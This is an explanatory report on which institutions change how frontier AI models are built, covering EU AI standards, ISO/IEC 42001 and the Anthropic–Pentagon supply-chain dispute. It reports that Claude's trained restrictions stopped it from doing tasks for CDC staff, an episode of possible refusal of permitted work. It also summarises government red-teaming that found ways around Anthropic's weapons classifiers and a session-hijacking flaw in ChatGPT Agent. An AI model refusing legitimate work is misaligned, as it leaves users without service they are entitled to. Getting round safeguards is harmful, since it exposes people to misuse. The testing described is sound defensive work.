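# Which unglamorous institutions actually change how frontier AI systems are built

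## What would show that an institution changed how a frontier model is built?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They choose what data a model learns from, how to train it, which requests it refuses and who may use it. People who want to influence those choices mostly look to statutes such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, international summits, or developers' own safety frameworks. Six less noticed kinds of institution also have some influence over developers: technical standards committees, government purchasing offices, insurers, courts, export-control offices, and the cloud providers whose data centres many developers rent.

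It is hard to show that any of the six institutions caused a change in a model, because a developer acts under many pressures at once and seldom says which one led to a decision. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy in the same week that it was fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use. The company gave competition as its reason, as Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN, and denied any link to the Pentagon talks, according to Gizmodo, though the timing suggests one. An outsider has no easy way to tell whether the denial is true or merely convenient.

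AI companies also disclose less about their models than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index's questions, but some companies did stop publishing figures they had published before. Training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed the least. Evidence that an institution changed what goes into a model would therefore be harder to find than evidence that it changed a published policy.

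### The stages at which a developer can be moved

Building a model takes several overlapping stages. The first is data collection, in which developers gather text, images and code from the internet, license or commission more, and then filter out duplicates, harmful passages and sometimes copyrighted or private material.

Training comes next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. In pre-training, a model gains broad knowledge by processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer and penalising the others.

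Safeguards are measures that limit what a released model will do. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as classifiers, which are smaller systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. A developer can add or adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so classifiers are a convenient way to satisfy an outside demand.

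Testing means checking, usually before release, what the model can do and how it fails. Developers run most tests themselves, but outside bodies run some, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. The results can lead developers to change their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added extra safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

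Release is the decision about who gets the model, when, and in what form. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. Terms of use come last and apply to deployers, the organisations that use or resell a model someone else built. They include an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service.

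Changes go much deeper at some of these stages than at others. Training on new data alters the model's weights, and undoing that can require retraining. Rewriting the terms of use leaves the model unchanged, and a developer can do it in an afternoon.

### The six institutions

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that no single organisation controls the whole frontier AI chain, which runs across borders from the model through computing power to the application. Each of the six institutions controls one part, and its power comes mainly from what it can withhold.

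| Institution | Who runs it | What it can withhold | Whom it binds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committees | Technical experts, many of them company employees, under national and international standards bodies | The easiest legal route into a market | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts the standard |
| Government purchasing offices | Civil servants and military buyers | Contracts | Companies that sell to that government |
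| Insurers | Private companies under public supervision | Cover against lawsuits and losses | Policyholders |
| Courts | Judges, and in some cases juries | Legal immunity | The parties to a case |
| Export-control offices | Government licensing staff; in the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Chips, and permission to send technology abroad | Exporters, chiefly chip makers but sometimes developers |
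| Cloud providers | Private companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Hosting: the computers that train and run models | Customers who accept the terms |

The last column shows a narrower reach than talk of "leverage" might suggest. A purchasing rule doesn't affect a developer with no government customers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some frontier companies, including Safe Superintelligence, put little weight on outside customers of any kind. Insurers can likewise influence only the companies that want their cover. Developers do hold some insurance, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists general liability and cyber policies among those that might pay out after an AI accident. Chip controls mostly bind the seller, so they affect a foreign developer by changing what it can buy.

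### Six tests of influence

The social scientist James Mahoney breaks a causal claim about a single case into three parts: a first event happened, a later outcome happened, and the first caused the second. Researchers establish the third part through process tracing, which means asking what each piece of evidence would rule out. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence into four types on this basis. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing one proves little. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, while not finding one weakens it only somewhat. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible without settling the question. A rare "doubly decisive" piece of evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Collier treats these types as rough guides, and they are best used that way here too.

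Two tests can rule out a claim that an institution had influence, though passing them does not prove it. First, there must be an act with a date, such as a ruling, a licence letter or a contract clause. Second, there must be a specific change that a person could look for before and after the act, such as a new classifier or a deleted dataset. "Takes safety more seriously" is too vague to count. The relevant date is when the developer learned of the act, which may be long before it took force, because companies act on what they see coming. The EU AI Act, for example, applies only in part and will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. A developer may well be adjusting already to duties that do not yet bind it.

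The third test is whether a record links the institution's act to the change, such as a court filing, a contract, an official letter, or a company statement that names the act as the reason. Such a record is the closest thing to direct proof, though people on both sides have motives to shade it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that lobbyists may overstate or understate their influence, while officials deny any outside influence at all. Similarly, an agency may exaggerate its role to get credit, and a developer may deny outside influence to look independent. A statement that embarrasses whoever makes it is therefore stronger evidence than a flattering one, and a sworn filing is stronger than a blog post. Dür also cautions that a lack of proof doesn't establish a lack of influence, since much pressure is applied in private.

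Fourth, a developer is less likely to have made a change anyway if it meant losing revenue, time or data, or delaying a release. Changes that require little sacrifice are ambiguous evidence, as the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 show. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories against 30 indicators and found an average of 53%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights from theft, one of the more demanding promises. The scores count only what companies disclosed, so real performance may be better. But even where a company scored well, the public evidence doesn't show whether signing changed what it did.

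The fifth test is persistence, or whether the change outlasts the pressure that produced it. Voluntary pledges have a poor record on this test. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported a review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, whose panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Persistence measures how deep an influence went more than whether it existed, because a safeguard that disappears the week a contract ends is fairly good evidence that the contract was keeping it in place.

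The sixth test is to consider rival causes, which weakens most claims of influence. Competition is nearly always one of them. As Gallagher puts it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a company that slows down loses ground to those that don't. Overlapping rules are another. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for published safety frameworks, so a developer that publishes one after its insurer asks has at least three other reasons to do so. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that two explanations can both be true of the same event, in which case the useful question is whether either would have been enough alone. It often helps to look at companies outside the institution's reach. If developers with no government contracts made the same change in the same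 month, a government purchasing office probably did not cause it.

### Three grades of evidence

A change is traced if the developer or an official record attributes it to the institution's act. Suppose an insurer tells a developer in March that it will not renew cover unless the model stops giving children information about drug doses. In May the developer adds a classifier that blocks such answers and cites the insurer's condition as the reason in its release notes. The attribution could be self-serving, but it is a specific claim that others can check.

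A timed change is one that followed an institution's act while other pressures were also at work. Suppose a purchasing office announces in January that it will buy only models that cite their sources. In February, a developer's competitor launches that feature and two large banks ask for it. If the developer retrains its model to cite sources in April, the office's announcement may have influenced that decision a great deal or not at all.

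Paper compliance is a certificate, policy or disclosure with no known change to the system. For example, a developer might earn a certificate for following a committee's risk-management standard after an auditor checks its meeting minutes and document templates. The data, weights, classifier settings and tests would be the same as before.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a formal reason to expect something close to this, which they call proxy compliance: a vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. In their model the vendor chooses how open to inspection it will be, and separately how much effort *e* it puts into reducing harm. Buyers demand a minimum of openness. Going beyond the minimum costs money and gives enforcers more evidence, so the vendor stops exactly there. Its effort then depends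 on what it expects to pay if something goes wrong:

*e* = (*λF* / *k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

Here *λF* is the scale of the penalty, *k* is the cost of effort, *H* is the exposure from the vendor's own openness and the buyer's monitoring, and *Δ* is the exposure that independent auditors add. Effort rises by this rule until the harm is fully prevented. Buyers who cannot easily switch supplier gain little from monitoring, so they monitor less, which lowers both *H* and effort.

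In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. It is 37% when buyers are locked in and there is no independent audit. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real market. The vendor's visible openness is identical in all three settings, so one could not tell them apart from the paperwork alone.

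Paper compliance can occur without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 169 interviews with company executives and found that policy and practice can diverge while an organisation is still learning to meet inconsistent, fast-changing demands. The grade is also provisional, because a later disclosure could show that the certificate reflected a real change.

### Influence, benefit and the cases nobody sees

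Passing all of these tests would show that an institution had influence, but not that the influence did any good. Suppose a court treated a developer's internal hazard reports as proof that it knew of a danger, and the developer then stopped writing them. The ruling would have a date, the change would be specific, and a memo might link the two, but the models would be less safe as a result. An institution can also improve one thing while worsening another, as when a safeguard blocks many legitimate requests along with dangerous ones. Showing whether a change was for the better therefore takes separate evidence from showing what caused it.

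The known cases are also a skewed sample. Dür notes that studies of influence lean towards unusually contentious decisions, because those get the most public attention. Courts are the best-studied example. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reviews four decades of research and concludes that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In the original model, by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, each side makes an imperfect estimate of how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal line. When the conduct is near that line, a modest difference between the estimates can put the two sides 34 percentage points apart on the plaintiff's chance of winning. Far from the line, the same difference puts them only about two points apart, and they settle. A developer that is clearly in the wrong may therefore pay a settlement and change its product without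 a court ever issuing a judgment.

Quiet compliance is also hard to see outside the courts. *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence* finds that some companies kept silent about a prominent environmental certificate they had earned, and attributes their silence to fear of looking hypocritical. In lobbying research, too, little is known about how often groups get what they want without visible effort, according to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026). Among the six institutions, courts publish many of their filings, while insurers and cloud providers negotiate mostly in private, so an empty public record is weaker evidence against an insurer's influence than against a court's.

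## Have standards committees changed frontier models?

Standards committees have probably not changed frontier models yet, as far as the public record shows. No frontier developer appears to have said that it changed a model's data, training or safeguards to satisfy a committee's standard. The best-documented effect of the European committee working on the AI Act is a delay to parts of the Act. By contrast, two government testing offices reported specific flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and both companies described fixing them.

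A technical standard is a written specification of how to make or do something, agreed among people with a stake in it. Companies often follow one because their customers expect it. In the EU, some standards also carry legal weight, which may give the committees that write them influence over AI developers.

### How a European standard gains force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same for "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, the Act requires providers to manage the risks of these systems, and a harmonised standard is supposed to specify how.

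The European Commission set out the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. The Commission first sends a formal request to recognised standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national bodies and write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on whether a draft fits the law, but they don't do any of the drafting.

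A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment. National bodies then normally hold a formal vote, and if they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

A published standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first checks the standard against the Act and its own request, using a checklist that includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. After citation, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat its system as meeting the matching parts of the law unless they can prove otherwise. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

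A Commission spokesperson told Kroet, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, that harmonised standards are voluntary but would make compliance much easier. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith illustrates the difference with radio equipment. Until 2025, that industry had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing themselves.

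### Missed deadlines and a disputed shortcut

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and asked for the standards by April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The committee missed the April deadline.

A new request in mid-2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of committee slides. The Act's first high-risk duties were due to apply that month, so companies would have had no time to adapt even if the committee had delivered on time. The Commission would also have had to check the standards before citing them.

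The slides list technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard as causes of the delay. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated arguments over working methods. He also points out that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no settled practice to write down. Long delays happen in much simpler fields too. Europe's main cement standard has been under revision for over a decade.

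CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would receive the finished drafts "for information and final comments". If a draft then did well at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

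Within about a week, leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked to reinstate the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to handpicked experts finishing the drafts, which they believed breached the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied, in effect, that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

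The critics' case seems strongest on how comments were handled. A serious objection raised at the enquiry could be left until a second edition while the first was already giving companies legal protection. But a standard that arrives after the law applies protects nobody, and the normal process had by then missed one deadline and was about to miss another.

Outsiders can see little of how the drafts change, so a developer could have shaped one without leaving a public trace. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no record of which companies or organisations the experts worked for. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this in July 2025. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but she wanted the Commission to ensure that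 the process became more open, as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later.

### One standard in force

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that standards work had accelerated significantly since December. The first standard approved was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its formal approval on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

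The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The first citation came nearly three and a half years after the first request, and as of late October the European Parliament briefing listed the rest of the standards as still under development. EN 18286 is also a poor test of the October shortcut, because it was about to go to public enquiry when the boards met. The six most delayed drafts will show whether the small group helped.

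EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself: who is responsible, what it documents, and how it controls a system from design to retirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that EN 18286 "changes everything", but the standard doesn't set a level of accuracy or a limit on dangerous capabilities. A provider that follows it could still end up with a better model.

### Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act

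The bigger obstacle to influence is scope. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* concerns high-risk systems, while the Act deals separately with general-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models is the provider of a high-risk system, so the standards are written for that company. They apply directly to the model's developer only if it sells such a system itself. Otherwise, any influence on the developer is indirect, for instance when the company behind the hiring tool asks for test results that it needs for its own paperwork.

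By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which it describes as a practical tool similar to a standard. Developers can follow the code to show how they meet their duties, but the Commission says only harmonised standards bring the legal protection of a presumption of conformity.

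The code also includes organisational requirements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment that makes developers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking severe risks. Developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. That could matter a great deal inside a company, since a risk team without computing power can't run many tests. But JTC 21 did not write the code, so any change the code produces is the work of a different institution.

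The Commission can also approach developers without relying on a standard. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Did the committee delay the law?

Under the original Act, duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, were to follow a year later. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the first duties would have applied.

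The amending law gives late standards as one of its reasons. It says that these, along with delays in other guidance and in setting up national authorities, put the rules at risk and could sharply raise the cost of compliance. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, calls the late standards the main reason for moving the first date. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the duties to a decision that standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead, so a further delay in the committee will not automatically postpone the law again.

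There was also strong political pressure to lighten the rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) described the Commission's package as meant to reduce burdens on European business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places the amendment in the same campaign for simplification and competitiveness, and complains that it only gave Brussels more time. The law contains several concessions largely unrelated to missing standards, including a softer duty to train staff in AI and wider relief for smaller companies.

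Late standards did not force lawmakers to act, either. Companies could have complied without them, at greater cost. The Commission could have written its own substitute rules, called common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to. Blaming a late committee was also fairly convenient for lawmakers under pressure from business.

Even so, the claim holds up reasonably well. The delay to the standards was public knowledge by April 2025, months before the Commission proposed moving the dates, and the law links the postponement to it. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have rushed through a postponement a week before the deadline if the standards had been ready, though some relief for business would probably have come anyway. In the terms used here, this is a traced change, but only to a timetable. Its immediate effect was to give providers of high-risk systems longer to meet the new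 duties.

The same law shows that legislators can influence a model's design more directly, without waiting for a committee. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The law lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards. These cover both training and the finished product, which EN 18286 does only indirectly. A committee could still influence the requirements later, because the law's test for safeguards depends partly on the state of the art, which a standard can record.

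### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate examines

Frontier developers already hold certificates for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has these and follows them. The auditor does not certify that a particular model is safe, and a company can keep its certificate while releasing very different models.

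Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates covering some of their AI cloud services or products, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic highlighted its policies, testing and oversight, and presented the certificate as building on existing measures such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement did not describe changing a model to pass, and the other companies don't appear to have reported doing so either. On this evidence, the certificates count as paper compliance for now.

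The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's quality-management requirement and decided that it could not. One reason was that the two define "risk" differently. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a hiring system unfairly rejects disabled applicants but is unlikely to hurt its maker's finances or reputation. A company focused on its own objectives might rank that risk low, but the Act's definition covers the harm to the applicants.

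An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful preparation for the European standard. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body that sells the document, says companies with one can map their existing procedures onto the Act's duties. That may save them work, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What hands-on testing changed in 2025

CAISI, the US testing office, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, have voluntary agreements with frontier developers under which they try to break a company's safeguards and then tell the company how they did it. This work is very different from drafting standards in a committee.

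OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

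The UK institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI said these led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Both institutes had tested successive versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with dangerous weapons. The institutes found several ways around the classifiers, including one general method that worked across many different requests. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than only blocking that method.

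These are traced changes at the safeguard stage. Cooperating with government testers makes a developer look responsible, but each company also admitted that outsiders had beaten its defences, and OpenAI's admission concerned a product already in use. The main rival explanation is that the companies' own testers, or independent researchers, would have found the same flaws. Perhaps they would have, but later, and even a short delay could have exposed ChatGPT Agent's users.

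Most of the fixes required little sacrifice from the companies. Neither company described giving up a major product or retraining the underlying model from scratch, and a developer already wants to stop strangers from hijacking its users' accounts. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the institutes could make a developer act against its commercial interest. The institutes also depended on the companies for access. Anthropic credited part of the success to giving testers unprotected versions of its systems and detailed information about its safeguards, and a less willing developer could have refused both.

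CAISI's 2026 test of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 is harder to interpret as evidence about voluntary testing, because it was connected to export controls on the model.

### The case for patience

Defenders of standards can reply that a comparison over a year or two unfairly favours the testers. A test helps one company fix one system, while a standard can reach every company that sells a similar product, including those that would never invite a government tester in. A standard also keeps working after public attention has moved on. On this view, it becomes influential late, when courts, customers and lawmakers start to rely on it.

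The legal part of this argument has a solid basis outside AI. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott*, a case about defective building material in Ireland, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. In 2024 the court recognised an overriding public interest in access to such standards. Judges can therefore be asked to rule on a technical document that began in a private committee. Under the AI Act, EN 18286 gained this legal status only in October 2026, and the high-risk duties it supports won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

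Lawmakers have begun to build AI standards into other rules. The Digital Omnibus lets makers of AI-enabled machinery rely on standards cited under the AI Act until dedicated machinery standards arrive. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, offered companies a possible defence if they followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to produce safety frameworks that explain how they incorporate national and international standards. A company could meet that duty by describing what it already does, so the law doesn't guarantee that standards will affect how models are trained.

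There is less evidence that standards influence developers through contracts. BSI advertises customer confidence and lower liability as benefits of EN 18286, which is plausible, but BSI sells the standard. Some groups are writing standards for insurers to use. No frontier developer is yet known to have changed a model because a customer demanded conformity with an AI standard.

The unfinished European standards are the most likely to change a frontier model. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should preferably set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for the company that makes it, and should include tests that others can repeat. If the standards on accuracy and robustness meet those criteria, the maker of a hiring tool will need figures for its system's performance, some of which will depend on the underlying frontier model. To keep such customers, the model's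 developer might then have to run new tests, or fix a model that fails them.

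## Can a military buyer make a developer give up its usage limits?

Through ordinary bargaining, the US Defense Department got Anthropic to agree to drop most of its limits on military use of its Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused an ultimatum to drop the last two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then went beyond cancelling Anthropic's contracts and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Anthropic kept both limits but lost the business. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

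### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national security customers. The department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed.

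Anthropic's usage policy for the department already had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, and it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version of Claude has a safeguard that can step in when it detects harmful activity, while Claude Gov's equivalent only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The two remaining limits were contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

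In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with an all-lawful-uses term, which would let the department use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the term into every department contract for AI services.

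A military operation that month added to the mistrust. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

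On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

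Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What the two laws bar

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
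|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What the department may bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | Its own contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for its work |
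| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Which court ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such actions |
| Result so far | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the department to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. No company had been publicly designated under § 3252 when the dispute began, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

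Hegseth's announcement on social media went well beyond § 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the law doesn't let the department bar a company from working with other agencies, or stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. But even the formal designation could have wide effects. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce might have to keep Claude away from any code they maintain under a military contract.

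### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims.

By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and disable or alter it. Anthropic delivers a finished model that doesn't change afterward. It can't see the department's prompts or shut the model down, and the department tests each new version before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings.

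The remaining issue was trust. Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo, in which he complained that Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment. She also held that they should have heard Anthropic's side first, and that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252.

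But Anthropic could still lose the department's business if it keeps its limits. Lin wrote in her order that the department is free to choose another AI supplier, and her March injunction did not require it to use Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes refusals of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with them to resolve the problem.

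The central legal question was what "manipulate" means in the 2018 law. The majority defined it as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, the developer's motive is irrelevant. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, and the refusal denies the customer a function.

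Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny quotes the statement that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that a clean break was reasonable, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. Anthropic had complained that it got no notice before the decision, but the court found this harmless because the company later made its case and lost.

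Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it must likewise mean a subversive act carried out by deception. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

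Henderson's reading seems better. The majority's definition would cover almost any product designed not to do something, which is a strange meaning for a word in a list of hostile acts. The majority has one good textual point, which is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law but "adversary" in the older one. The majority used that difference to avoid directly contradicting the California court, saying it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law.

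### Was it the contract or the criticism?

The two courts did disagree about why the department acted, and the reason matters for judging a military buyer's power. If the department designated the company because it refused to sign, it was punishing the company for keeping its usage limits. If the department was reacting to the company's public criticism, a quieter company might have kept the same limits and lost only the contract.

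Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning on this point. The department gave Anthropic a $200 million contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company refused the term.

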